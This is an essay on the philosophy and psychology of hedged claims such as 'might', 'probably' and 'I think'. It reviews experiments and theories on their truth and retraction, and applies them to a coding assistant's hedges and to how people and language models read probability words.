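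When John was deciding about the drug, 85% of participants chose "False", compared with 67% when he was checking up on his doctor. The researchers expected a difference in this direction, but a large majority called the claim false even when the question was about the doctor's competence, which is very different from the original Fat Tony results. Beddor and Egan suggest that some people may have lost track of John's question, or that the drug's danger kept their attention on whether it worked. One of their reviewers suggested that "might cure you", which is about the future, may express a different kind of possibility from "might be dead". Some participants who saw John deciding about the drug may also have chosen "False" as the safer answer, since "True" could encourage him to take a harmful drug.

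A second experiment, with 120 participants in the analysis, again involved Fat Tony. In one version, a detective is investigating the murder of one of Fat Tony's enemies and asks an informant whether a forensic expert's claim that Fat Tony might be dead is true. In the other, the police are reviewing the expert's work, and the detective asks another forensic expert the same question. Both the informant and the second expert know that Fat Tony is alive. In the murder investigation, 59% of participants chose "No, it's not," compared with only 33% in the review, so changing the purpose of the question reversed the majority.

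A third experiment checked whether people had noticed the detective's purpose. In the murder investigation, 89% said that she mostly wanted to know whether Fat Tony was alive, compared with 20% in the review. Yet 41% still called the expert's claim true in the murder investigation, and failure to notice her purpose can explain only a small part of that. Some of them may have judged the claim charitably, by the evidence the expert had.

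Beddor and Egan propose a "flexible relativism" to explain these results. The truth of a "might" claim still depends on who assesses it, but assessors can use either their own information or the speaker's, and they tend to use whichever is more relevant to the question under discussion. For example, someone who wants to know where Fat Tony is will use the best information available, while someone judging whether the expert was competent will use the expert's.

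This theory also covers the exchange in which Billy irritably asks Alex why she said the keys might be in the drawer. For that question, her earlier information matters rather than what she knows now, so she can stand by her claim. If he had only told her that the keys weren't there, she might have said she was wrong. Retraction is less flexible on this view, because retracting a claim signals that the speaker no longer accepts it, and that always depends on what the speaker knows now. This would explain why people think Sally can take back a claim they don't call false.

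Contextualists can offer a simpler explanation, based on their reply that a listener may be denying only the embedded claim. Participants who said the expert's claim wasn't true may have meant only that Fat Tony isn't dead, and they would be more likely to mean this when the detective is asking about Fat Tony.

To test this explanation, Beddor and Egan replaced "might" with "probably". A person can have good reason to reject "It's probably so" without being able to say that it isn't so. In one of their stories, a doctor runs a test that indicates a 75% chance that John doesn't have strep throat, and tells him "You probably don't have strep throat." Two days later, a more informative test indicates a 90% chance that he does, and he asks a second doctor whether what the first doctor said is true. The second doctor can't be certain that John has strep throat, so she isn't in a position to simply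 deny the embedded claim, "You don't have strep throat."

The purpose of the question still mattered. When John wanted to know whether to take antibiotics, 27% of participants thought the second doctor should answer "Yes, it is". When he wanted to know whether he could rely on the first doctor, 61% did. This counts against the contextualist explanation but doesn't rule it out, because participants could only choose between "yes" and "no". Someone who took the question to be about strep throat could have picked the answer that was more likely to be right. A version in which the first doctor says "You don't have strep throat" would help settle this.

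### "I think" behaves like "might"

The theories in this debate are all about words such as "might" and "probably". In *Eavesdropping*, Phillips and Mandelkern (2020) asked whether the same patterns would appear with "I think", which nobody uses these theories to explain. They repeated three of the earlier experiments and added versions in which the speaker reports what she thinks.

In the first study, with 242 participants, Sally says "I think Joe is in Boston." People agreed more strongly that she could take this back than that it was false, just as they did for "Joe might be in Boston". Retraction ratings didn't differ significantly between the two versions, but people were somewhat more willing to call the "I think" claim false than the "might" claim, perhaps because "I think" is stronger.

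The second used the strep throat story, with 473 participants in the analysis. The first doctor says either "You probably don't have strep throat" or "I don't think you have strep throat". The table shows how many participants chose "No, it's not" when John asked whether this was true.

| What the first doctor says | John is deciding about antibiotics | John is checking on the doctor |
|---|---|---|
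| "You probably don't have strep throat" | 83% | 29% |
| "I don't think you have strep throat" | 75% | 27% |

In the third, 405 participants read about the two inspectors. Agreement that at least one of them must be wrong averaged 4.62 for "could have", 5.16 for "I think" and 5.69 for plain statements. Both hedged forms were rated significantly lower than plain statements, and the difference between the two hedged forms wasn't quite significant.

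The results for "I think" are hard to explain by the listener's information. Whether the doctor's statement "I don't think you have strep throat" was true depends on what she thought at the time, which a later test can't change. Yet three-quarters of the participants who read about the antibiotics said that her statement wasn't true. Expressivism has a similar problem, because a sincere report of what someone thinks is surely true. Contextualists can't easily explain the results either, since "I think" seems to be about the speaker's mind, whichever evidence is relevant in the conversation.

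Phillips and Mandelkern conclude that something more general explains both sets of results, so the experiments don't help to choose between theories of "might". They assume that similar patterns have a single cause. They admit that they can't rule out two separate causes, but it would be quite a coincidence if two causes produced such similar results in three experiments. The conclusion weakens the case for relativism and expressivism more than the case for contextualism, because supporters of the first two have relied heavily on these judgements, whereas many philosophers treat contextualism as the default.

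They sketch two explanations that would cover both forms. In the first, people judge what the speaker proposes to do to the conversation. A doctor who tells John either "You probably don't have strep throat" or "I don't think you have strep throat" is proposing to leave open the possibility that he is well. That was a bad proposal given the facts about his throat but a good one given the doctor's evidence, so listeners' judgments depend on which of these they care about. In the second, the speaker uses the hedge to put forward the embedded claim cautiously. Listeners can then judge either the embedded claim or the whole statement, and they are more likely to judge the embedded claim when it answers their question.

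Reports of what other people think could be used to test the first explanation. Someone who says "John's mother thinks that he doesn't have strep throat" usually isn't proposing to leave anything open. People should therefore accept the sentence as true even if they know that John has it, as long as his mother does think he doesn't. The exception is when everyone in the conversation treats her as an authority on his illness.

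The results for "I think" also suggest that people who want to know about the subject may call a first-person hedge untrue, even though a better-informed listener who takes it literally has nothing to dispute. "I'm not sure" may be a safer wording if the speaker says nothing else, because, unlike "I think", it doesn't lean towards an answer.

### Differences between people

People were less willing to call a claim false, or to say that one of two speakers must be wrong, when the claim used "might" or "could have" than when it stated the same falsehood plainly. This is the most stable result in these experiments. The share of people who call a "might" claim false varies much more. In Beddor and Egan's experiments alone, it ranged from 33% to 85%, depending on the story and on what the listener wanted to know. People also gave different answers to the same question about the same story, and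 an average can't show whether they were individually unsure or held firm but opposite views.

In *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell reanalysed the data from Knobe and Yalcin's and Khoo and Phillips's experiments and found substantial variation between individuals. They then ran an experiment with several phases and sessions to classify each participant as a contextualist, a relativist or an objectivist. On their version of objectivism, the truth of a "might" claim depends on what someone who knew all the facts at the end of an enquiry would judge to be true. This standard goes further than Hacking's, which counted only what a practicable investigation would reveal.

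The three positions lead to different judgements of a claim Anthony Fauci made in March 2020. Fauci, a prominent American health official, said of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine that "it might be effective" against Covid-19. By July, he had concluded that all the randomised controlled trials showed it wasn't.

| Question about the claim of March 2020 | Contextualism | Relativism | Objectivism |
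|---|---|---|---|
| Was it true in March? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it true in July? | Yes | No | No |
| Should he retract it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was he at fault for making it? | No | No | No |

The table shows why a single question about truth can't identify a relativist. Someone who is asked only in July and says the claim is false could be a relativist or an objectivist. To find out which, a researcher also has to ask how that person judges the claim on the information available in March. The earlier experiments mostly asked each person for one verdict, so the people who called Expert B's claim false may have had different reasons.

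Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell found some of the first experimental evidence that people shift from judging a "might" claim true to judging it false, as relativists describe. Participants' judgements about whether two speakers disagreed also matched their judgements about truth. Participants could distinguish whether a claim was true from whether the speaker was justified in making it, so people who call a reasonable "might" claim false aren't necessarily accusing the speaker of carelessness.

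The results on retraction were less favourable to relativism. Under MacFarlane's rule, a speaker must retract an earlier claim if it isn't true as assessed from her present situation. Knobe and Yalcin had asked only whether retraction would be appropriate, which is a weaker standard. It may be appropriate for Sally to say "scratch that" to help the conversation along, even if letting her claim stand would not be wrong.

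Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell therefore tested whether the people they had classified follow MacFarlane's rule. In a second experiment, they repeated the test and also asked participants what they believed about the rule. On average, people had no strong preference about whether a speaker should retract a "might" claim. Only objectivists with training in logic applied the rule. This is awkward for relativists, because objectivists don't think the claim was ever true.

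## What changes when the speaker is a language model?

The speakers in the Fat Tony experiments and their successors were all human. Experiments with AI advisers have measured trust, reliance and blame, but none of those considered here asked participants whether a model's "might" claim was true or reasonable, or whether the model should take it back. People mostly accept that an expert spoke truly when he said that Fat Tony might be dead. We can only infer that they would judge a coding assistant's "might" claim about module X the same way.

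HERA's *NIHAI* page describes a European research project on what people expect from conversations with AI. It lists several studies in preparation that compare norms of assertion for chatbots and human speakers. A norm of assertion is a standard a statement must meet to be proper, for example that the speaker knows it to be true.

People could judge a model's hedged claims differently from a person's, because it is less clear what information a model has and because some philosophers deny that models make claims at all.

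### What counts as the assistant's information?

So far, we have treated the error trace as the assistant's only information. But a model's output also depends on its training, and many assistants can use tools to run a program or a search and receive the result as text. The assistant's information could therefore be what the conversation contains, what the model retains from training, or what a tool would return.

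The narrowest option is to count only the text of the conversation, including any files the assistant has opened. Before the programmer pastes in her test result, that text doesn't rule out module X, so speaker contextualists would call the reply true. She can check this by scrolling up. But at least some of what the assistant retains from training has to count too, because it couldn't connect a trace to a module without having learned something about programming.

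It is hard to say how much information a language model has. Suppose module X is a public library whose release notes state that version 4 can't cause this kind of crash. If the notes were in the training data and the model retains them, its information may have ruled out module X from the start. But a model can produce a fact in answer to one question but not another. People also forget things until someone prompts them, and the theories don't settle whether a speaker has information that she can't recall at the time. The programmer could open a new conversation and ask directly whether version 4 of module X can cause the crash. If the assistant consistently answers no, there is a good case for counting the release notes as part of its information, and its original reply looks careless. If its answers vary, the case is much weaker.

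Information from training can also be out of date. If the programmer is using version 5, which brought the fault back, the old notes don't rule out module X, even if the assistant assumes they do. Speaker contextualists usually ask what the speaker knows, and a false belief that module X is ruled out isn't knowledge.

Suppose the assistant has permission to run the programmer's test, which takes twenty seconds, but replies without running it. Hacking would count the test's result, because the assistant could feasibly have run it. Speaker contextualists normally wouldn't, and this seems right, since a person with an unopened letter on her desk doesn't yet have the information inside it. The unused tool matters more to whether the reply was reasonable, because an assistant that could easily have settled the question had less excuse for guessing.

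The table applies these options to the sentence "The bug might be in module X", assuming the release notes are accurate and the test is conclusive.

| What counts as the assistant's information | Before the user pastes in the result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and general knowledge of programming | True | False |
| The above and the release notes from training | False | False |
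| The conversation and the result of a test it could run | False | False |

Once the test result is in the conversation, it makes little difference which option is correct. The programmer and the assistant now both know the result that rules out module X, so contextualists and relativists can agree that it would be false to say "The bug might be in module X" again. With the weaker test, which misses one fault in twenty, the second claim would still be true, although the probability that the bug is there is only about 3%. The theories still disagree about the first reply. Speaker contextualists consider it true because it was about the earlier information, while relativists would now call it false and expect the assistant to withdraw it.

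A model may also fail to use something in the conversation, especially if the conversation is long. If the assistant blames module X again after the programmer has pasted in her result, she would be right to complain, because she had supplied everything it needed. That holds even if the assistant could be said to have missed the result, as a person who wasn't listening would.

A colleague who hears about the test will probably remember it tomorrow, but a model that has the result pasted into one conversation won't have it in a new one unless the product carries notes between them. If another programmer with the same trace asks the same model without the result and gets the same reply, speaker contextualists should call that reply true. For their theory to work, the speaker has to be the model in one particular conversation, because the model as a whole is answering many people at once, each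 of whom has given it different information.

A much stricter view is that a language model has no information of the relevant kind. In *The Human and the Mechanical*, Giannakidou and Mari (2024) argue that someone who says "John must be at home" indicates that she has weighed her evidence and judged whether he is there. Her judgement rests partly on evidence about the world and partly on her own preferences and private beliefs. They argue that ChatGPT has neither, so it can only mimic the judgement. If they are right, the assistant's "might" only appears to result from weighing the trace.

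This argument is less convincing for an assistant that can run code, since test results depend on how the program actually behaves. That probably wouldn't change Giannakidou and Mari's minds, because they follow Aristotle in holding that only beings with language and reason can form judgements, and they exclude machines by definition. But the programmer doesn't need to settle whether the assistant judged anything, because that doesn't affect whether the trace leaves module X open as a possibility.

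### Does a language model assert anything?

Asserting something means, roughly, stating it as true and becoming answerable for it. If language models can't do this, the assistant may have no assertions to retract.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models can't assert. He uses "assertion" in a narrow sense, for speech that passes on knowledge because the speaker gives her word, as part of a shared inquiry. His starting point is Paul Grice's theory that conversation is a cooperative activity in which people try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The argument has six steps:

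1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the listener, which is a disposition to give proper weight to the listener's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. They are therefore incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful human assertions do.
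5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. Present language models therefore can't make assertions.

The second step is the most surprising, because a coding assistant seems to take the programmer's goal into account. Almotahari defends it by appealing to fairness. When two people cooperate and one shows the other respect, the other ought to return it. You owe someone an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is responding. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, since you would otherwise owe it some in return. He suggests that this is because present models can't suffer the harm that disrespect causes, such as feeling small.

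Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike video games that reward cruelty to virtual animals. The players know the animals aren't real, but the pretence still affects their feelings.

Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to weigh the listener's goal and act on it, and the definition doesn't mention vulnerability to harm. A critic of the argument from fairness could say that a model has this disposition but we still owe it nothing, because duties of fairness apply only to beings that can be harmed. Almotahari answers that the duty to reciprocate comes from the role respect plays in making a conversation succeed, so anything that played the same role would create the same duty. The disagreement is about whether listeners learn from a speaker because she cares about getting things right for them, or simply because what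 she says is reliable.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller defend something like the second answer with the example of an airport loudspeaker. They ask why an employee makes an assertion when she reads out an announcement if a computer doesn't make one when it produces the same announcement. Passengers use the message for the same purpose and seem to learn from it in the same way. Almotahari denies that they learn in the same way. In his view, a listener who discovers that a speaker was indifferent to her goal loses the justification that the speaker's word would have given her. She may still learn something if she has separate evidence that the speaker is reliable, but then she is using the speaker as an indicator, like a clock. He concedes that people may often learn from each other this way too, which makes the difference between models and ordinary human speakers smaller than his conclusion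 suggests.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that users can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot without treating its statements as commitments. In his example, a future version of the assistant Alexa tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, which is when it starts in Hong Kong. The user complains, and Alexa apologises and promises to be more careful. The complaint, the apology and the promise all presuppose that Alexa owed the user a true statement. Yet Alexa doesn't seem capable of responsibility, and it isn't clear who else is responsible for what it says. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap".

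Other philosophers fill the gap by treating a chatbot as a proxy for its owner, who is then responsible for what it says. Löhr thinks this misdescribes how people interact with chatbots. He would prefer to broaden the concept of responsibility to cover chatbots themselves, and he thinks the alternative is to deny that they really speak.

Almotahari can accept that people talk to chatbots this way, because people also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan similarly advises caution with words such as "believes", "knows" and "thinks", which can encourage people to see models as human-like. The way users talk doesn't prove that a chatbot has commitments. Löhr's claim about users is still relevant to how they judge hedges, and experiments could test it.

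The two sides imply different ways of judging the reply about module X. If the assistant can make assertions, saying "might" commits it to less than a plain statement would. The programmer can object that it had no grounds for the claim, and the assistant can retract the claim by saying "Sorry, module X is ruled out." If the assistant is only an indicator, its "might" is more like a fuel gauge reading. The programmer would want to know how often the bug turns out to be in a module the assistant mentions this way. A later message clearing module X would be a new reading, not a retraction. She might call the first reply unreliable, but calling it careless would make little sense.

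If the owner's information also decides whether a "might" claim is true, the proxy view would make nearly every "might" claim about the program true. The company's staff have never seen the trace, so for all they know the bug might be in almost any module. A supporter of the proxy view can avoid this odd result by holding the company responsible for the reply while judging the reply's truth by the information in the conversation.

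The programmer can estimate how likely the embedded claim is to be true and decide what to do next without settling any of this. She can also judge whether the assistant's sentence, read as ordinary English, is true given the trace, even if the assistant is only an indicator.

### Human and AI advisers

People may trust a human expert more than an AI system simply because they expect the human to be better at the task. To control for this, Kneer and Loi (2025), in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, compared trust in AI and human agents with the same relevant abilities. Across experiments with 1,276 participants in five areas of application, about half trusted the two equally, and the rest trusted one more than the other. The results varied considerably between areas.

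They also asked who was responsible when the interaction caused harm. Participants held human agents more responsible than AI agents, but blamed the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of human agents. This result fits the proxy view better than Löhr's, because people seem to shift some responsibility to the humans behind the system. However, people might react differently to a false statement that harmed nobody.

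Other comparisons found preferences for both humans and AI. In *Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), a study of ethical decisions, participants considered human experts more morally trustworthy but less capable than AI, and accepted the AI's recommendations more often. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a related study about minimising casualties in defence and saving lives in search and rescue. Participants from OECD countries again considered humans less capable but more morally trustworthy, while Indian participants trusted humans more than AI.

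The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a study in which people moved their judgements further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's, in both health care and finance. The human expert had more influence in health care than in finance, while the AI had about the same influence in both. The larger gap in health care therefore came from how people saw the human experts, perhaps because they trusted doctors more than financial advisers. Similarly, whether a programmer treats a coding assistant's "might" differently from a colleague's may depend on what she thinks of her colleagues.

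### Judging the adviser and judging the advice

A person's opinion of a speaker can differ from her opinion of a particular claim. The programmer may think the assistant is excellent at reading traces and still reject its reply about module X because of her test. She shouldn't conclude that the assistant is incompetent, since a skilled engineer with only the trace could have said the same thing.

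PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports an experiment that partly separates the effect of the speaker from the effect of the advice. The 1,502 American participants read fictional conversations in which someone asked for health advice. They trusted a human nurse more than an AI one, but their trust depended more on how intuitive the advice was, so they relied heavily on their own sense of what was plausible. That is sensible for someone with good information, but it could also lead people to dismiss a correct warning because it surprises them.

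People also seem to take some account of how strong their own evidence is. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants made visual judgements and could revise them after advice from another person or an algorithm. When the advice contradicted their first choice, they reversed it about 30% of the time, and more often when the task was harder and when their first choice was wrong. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), participants answered general knowledge questions and received advice from ChatGPT that was about as accurate as their own answers. They accepted 58% of the advice that differed from their first answer. Because the tasks were so different, comparing the two percentages doesn't show much about people's attitudes to algorithms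 and chatbots.

People's beliefs about the speaker and their trust in it can also change largely independently. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment with 470 people, some of whom watched a short video that presented language models as companions, machines or tools. Those who saw the companion video judged models' cognitive and emotional capacities to be more developed. The machine and tool videos affected attitudes towards models but not beliefs about their mental capacities.

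Reminding people that the speaker is a machine may make little difference. In *As a Large Language Model*, Banks (2025) asked 800 participants to evaluate an exchange between a user and ChatGPT, with or without the phrase "As a large language model" in the reply. The phrase had a weak effect, which depended on whether the topic was technical.

The wording of a claim can change what people do without changing their opinion of the speaker. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a robot disagreed with its human partner about how to do a shared task. When it said "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% of participants adapted to it. When it said "I know the best way of doing the task", 90% did, but the two groups rated its trustworthiness about the same. The 90% figure comes from a follow-up study with 52 people and the 79% figure from an earlier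 study, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The robot also used scripted phrases, so these results are only a rough guide to how people respond to a language model that hedges.

People may not notice when a chatbot hedges its medical advice. Participants in *But it sounded confident* rated chatbots as confident whether the wording was firm or tentative. This may partly reflect weak hedges, since one of the tentative answers was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which is fairly reassuring despite the "probably". In some cases, such as a child with a high fever, participants were significantly less willing to follow the advice than their ratings of its confidence would suggest.

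## How probable do people take a hedged claim to be?

A listener who notices a hedge can estimate how likely the speaker seems to think the claim is, or how likely she herself should now think it is. These estimates can differ widely. For example, the programmer may take the assistant's "might" to convey a chance of about 40% that the bug is in module X, but put the chance at 3% because of her own test. Most experiments measure the first estimate, which depends less on what each listener already knows.

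### From words to percentages

Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on probability words since the 1960s. A single number is crude, because a vague word covers a range of probabilities and fits some better than others. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) therefore represents each word as a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, called a membership function. The curve is at 0 for probabilities that the word doesn't describe at all, at 1 for those it definitely describes, and in between for those it describes to some degree. For example, a person's curve for "likely" could be at 0 for a 30% chance, at 0.5 for 55% and at 1 for 75%.

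The results don't seem to depend much on the method. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) describes a study in which people gave the best single number for each of 18 expressions, the range of numbers that would suit it, and the expressions that would suit each number. The three methods gave very similar results.

On average, people place "likely" at around 70% and "unlikely" at 30% or less, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* covers 24 studies that asked people for such numbers. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" averaged 84%, but the figures varied widely between and within studies. "Possible" is even vaguer, and Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

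Much of this variation is between people. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several literature reviews suggest that each person is fairly consistent, so one person will usually take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, while another will usually take it to mean at least 75%. Other studies dispute this, because interpretations also change with context. People take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common, and the severity of the outcome can matter too.

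Some organisations try to standardise these words by assigning them probability ranges. "Likely" means 66–90% on the scale of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% on that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% on NATO's. But EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites experiments in which people often interpreted the IPCC's terms differently from its conversion table, and showing them the table helped only slightly. They tended to read terms for high probabilities as too low and terms for low probabilities as too high.

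### "May", "might" and the speaker's confidence

Some linguists think that "may" is stronger than "might" in sentences like "The bug may be in module X." On one theory, speakers use "may" for a possibility that fits their expectations, and "might" for one that fits what they know but not what they expect. Karawani and Waldon tested this in three experiments in *May or Might?*. In the first, 61 people read sentences that differed only in the modal verb, such as "Confounding factors may have skewed the results of the doctors' study." They used sliders from 0% to 100% to rate how likely the speaker thought the embedded claim was, and how certain the speaker was of it.

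| Verb | Average likelihood | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| "could" | 55 | 46 |
| "might" | 55 | 47 |
| "may" | 60 | 55 |
| "must" | 79 | 75 |

"May" scored significantly higher than "might" on both questions, but the difference had no clear effect in conversation. If "may" conveys a likely possibility, it should sound odd to answer "The local zoo may be shut down this year" with "Yeah, it may be, but it's extremely unlikely." In the second experiment, 240 people rated how natural such replies sounded on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were 5.72 for "may" and 5.62 for "might". The third experiment, on sentences such as "The mileage must be 138,000, but it might not be", didn't find a conclusive difference either. A user would therefore be unwise to read much into a model's choice between the two words.

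The average of 55 for "might" is surprisingly high for a word that only means something isn't ruled out. That fits Dougherty and Rysiew's point that mentioning a possibility suggests a reason to take it seriously. Sbardolini (2021), in *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty*, notes that "It might be raining. Let's stay in" sounds natural, while "It might be raining. Let's go out" sounds odd. He explains this with a model of two people who want to make the same choice. The speaker thinks rain is more likely than not but isn't sure the listener agrees, and "might" lets her suggest a plan while revealing that doubt. There are also simpler explanations for the average. Participants who had no idea could have left the slider near the middle, and many of the sentences, which came from real texts, were plausible anyway.

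A hedge also affects how confident the speaker seems. In one of the six studies in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Oba and Berger asked 400 people to imagine shopping for a product and read one of four versions of a comment that praised it. Ratings of the speaker's confidence on a 7-point scale averaged 5.61 for versions with "argue" ("Arguably" or "I'd argue") and 4.17 for versions with "feels like". Versions that mentioned the speaker, such as "It feels to me like", averaged 5.43, compared with 4.49 for those that didn't.

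Speakers also seemed more confident when they hedged in the first person, even though "to me" appears to restrict a claim to one person's opinion. Oba and Berger suggest that speakers who attach themselves to a claim seem more willing to stand by it. The effect was larger for speakers with more expertise. When an experienced restaurant server recommended a dish, "I feel like" scored 5.18 for confidence and "It feels like" scored 3.67. For a new server, the scores were 3.52 and 2.68. Listeners were also more easily persuaded by speakers who seemed confident.

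It is unclear whether this applies to "I'm not sure, but the bug seems to be in module X". Oba and Berger's first-person hedges all express some belief in the claim, whereas "I'm not sure" draws attention to the speaker's doubt. The speakers were also human, and a user may not think that a language model is vouching for a claim when it says "I".

### Learning how a speaker uses "might"

Averages across people are less useful to a listener who knows the speaker. If a colleague says "probably" only when she is nearly sure, a listener who has worked with her can allow for that. *I know what you're probably going to say* (Schuster and Degen, 2020) tested how quickly people learn a speaker's habits of this kind.

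They first measured what people expect from a speaker they know nothing about. The 420 participants saw a gumball machine on a table, too high for a little girl to see into. She asked for a blue gumball, say, and an adult told her how likely she was to get one. Participants divided 100 points among two possible replies and "something else", for machines with various proportions of blue and orange gumballs. Their expectations differed: one participant thought the adult would prefer "You'll probably get a blue one" to "You might get a blue one" only if more than 75% of the gumballs were blue, while another set the boundary just above 50%.

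Participants' judgments of "might" also depended on the available alternatives. They thought "might" suited a machine with 75% blue gumballs when the only other option was the plain "You'll get a blue one", but not when "probably" was also an option. "Might" can therefore suggest a low probability, even though its literal meaning allows a high one, because a speaker who thought the claim was probable could have said so.

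In the next experiment, 80 new participants watched 20 short videos of a speaker describing machines that the participants could see. Half saw a cautious speaker and half a confident one. The table shows the proportion of gumballs that had the requested colour when the speaker used each form.

| What the speaker says | Cautious speaker | Confident speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "You might get a blue one" | 60% | 25% |
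| "You'll probably get a blue one" | 90% | 60% |
| "You'll get a blue one" | 100% | 100% |

Participants then predicted what the same speaker would say about other machines. For a machine with 60% of the requested colour, they expected "might" from the cautious speaker and "probably" from the confident one. But the cautious speaker had said "might" more often in the videos, so participants could have just learned which word each speaker preferred. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 80 people and equal numbers of "might" and "probably", and the two groups still gave different predictions.

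A final experiment tested how people interpret the words. After watching similar videos, 80 people heard the speaker describe a machine that was hidden from them, and divided ten coins among nine machines to show their guesses about which one it was. For both "might" and "probably", people bet on machines with more of the requested colour if they had watched the cautious speaker. This adjustment is correct because the cautious speaker uses both words for higher probabilities.

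Schuster and Degen explain these results with a mathematical model in which a speaker can truthfully use an expression if the probability of the event is above that expression's threshold. If the thresholds are 60% for "probably" and 90% for "almost certainly", a speaker who says "It will probably snow" most likely has a probability between 60% and 90% in mind, because above 90% she could have said "almost certainly". If her thresholds are 75% and 95% instead, the same sentence suggests 75–95%. If she also dislikes the phrase "almost certainly", its absence is only weak evidence that the probability is below 95%, and the range becomes 75–100%.

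The listener works backwards from the word to the probability:

P(φ | word) ∝ P(φ) × P(word | φ)

Here φ is the probability the speaker wants to convey, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For each value of φ, the listener multiplies how plausible that value was beforehand by how likely this speaker would be to choose the word to convey it. Watching the videos gives her a better idea of the speaker's word choices, and so of the second term. In the version of the model that best matched the participants' answers, listeners learn both the speaker's thresholds and which words the speaker prefers.

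A programmer could presumably learn how a coding assistant uses "might" in the same way, but it would probably take her longer. Participants saw the gumballs each time the speaker described them. The programmer finds out where a bug was only after she has fixed it, and she then learns only whether the assistant was right, not how likely that location was. The assistant's use of "might" may also change when the company updates the model. Each participant watched only one speaker, so this study can't show whether they were learning about that speaker or just about the task. In separate work, Schuster and Degen found evidence that people do adjust to individual speakers.

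### What the hedge adds to what the listener knows

A listener who has worked out what the speaker means must still decide what to believe. To do this, the listener estimates how often the speaker would make the hedged statement if the claim in it were true, and how often if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using evidence, combines these two rates with the probability the listener first gave the claim, called the prior.

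Suppose the programmer, before running her test, thinks that there is a 10% chance that the bug is in module X. From experience, she knows that the assistant says "The bug might be in module X" in 60% of the cases where it is there and in 20% of those where it isn't. The probability after hearing the hedge, called the posterior, is:

P(bug in X | "might") = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

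Of 100 similar hypothetical crashes, ten have the bug in module X. The assistant says the bug "might" be there in six of those ten and in 18 of the other 90. So the bug is in module X in six of the 24 crashes where the assistant says "might", or a quarter of them.

The result depends on the difference between the two rates, as the table shows for the same prior of 10%.

| "Might" when the bug is in X | "Might" when it is elsewhere | Probability after the hedge |
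|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | about 5% |

If the assistant says "might" equally often in both situations, the hedge carries no information, and the programmer should stay at 10%. In the last row, the hedge makes the claim less likely. This could happen if the assistant usually says "The bug is in module X" when the bug is there and keeps "might" for its weaker guesses. The programmer should then treat the lack of a plain statement as evidence that the bug is elsewhere.

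The prior matters just as much. If the programmer had thought there was a 50% chance the bug was in module X, the hedge in the first row would have raised it to 75%. So two people who understand "might" in the same way can reasonably end up with very different probabilities. This may partly explain why people give a higher number to the same word when the event is common, although the answer to a question about what the speaker meant shouldn't depend on what the listener believes about the event.

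Suppose she starts from the 25% and then runs the weaker test, which misses one fault in twenty. A clean result lowers the probability to (0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75), or just under 2%. Without the assistant's reply it would be about 0.6%, so the reply still raises the probability, but her own test matters far more.

She should not count the same evidence twice. If she based her 10% partly on the lines in the trace that mention module X, and the assistant is only responding to those lines, its reply gives her no new evidence. She should change her estimate only if the reply draws on something in the trace that she missed or on information about the module that she doesn't have. This calculation shows what a listener should conclude. The gumball experiments suggest that people reason roughly this way about a speaker's choice of words, but they don't show that users estimate how often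 a model's hedged claims are true.

### The same words for people and models

Language models also interpret hedges, for example when a user asks for a summary of a medical report. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared how 94 people and ten models converted 14 uncertainty phrases into probabilities. A typical question gave the sentence "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thinks rain is. The first part of the study used statements about things that readers couldn't know, such as whether somebody's boss has two pets, so their own beliefs could have little influence on their answers.

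Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers significantly better than individual participants did on average. The models' answers also varied less than people's. A model's answers can therefore show how people usually interpret "likely" while understating how much readers differ.

The second part used statements that were plainly true or false, such as a claim about the capital of Peru. The question was still what the speaker believed, so whether the statement was true shouldn't have affected the answer. But six of the best-performing models rated the same phrases 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was almost 50 points. People showed a much smaller difference. With 400 further statements, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers to false statements, by about 6 to 17 points.

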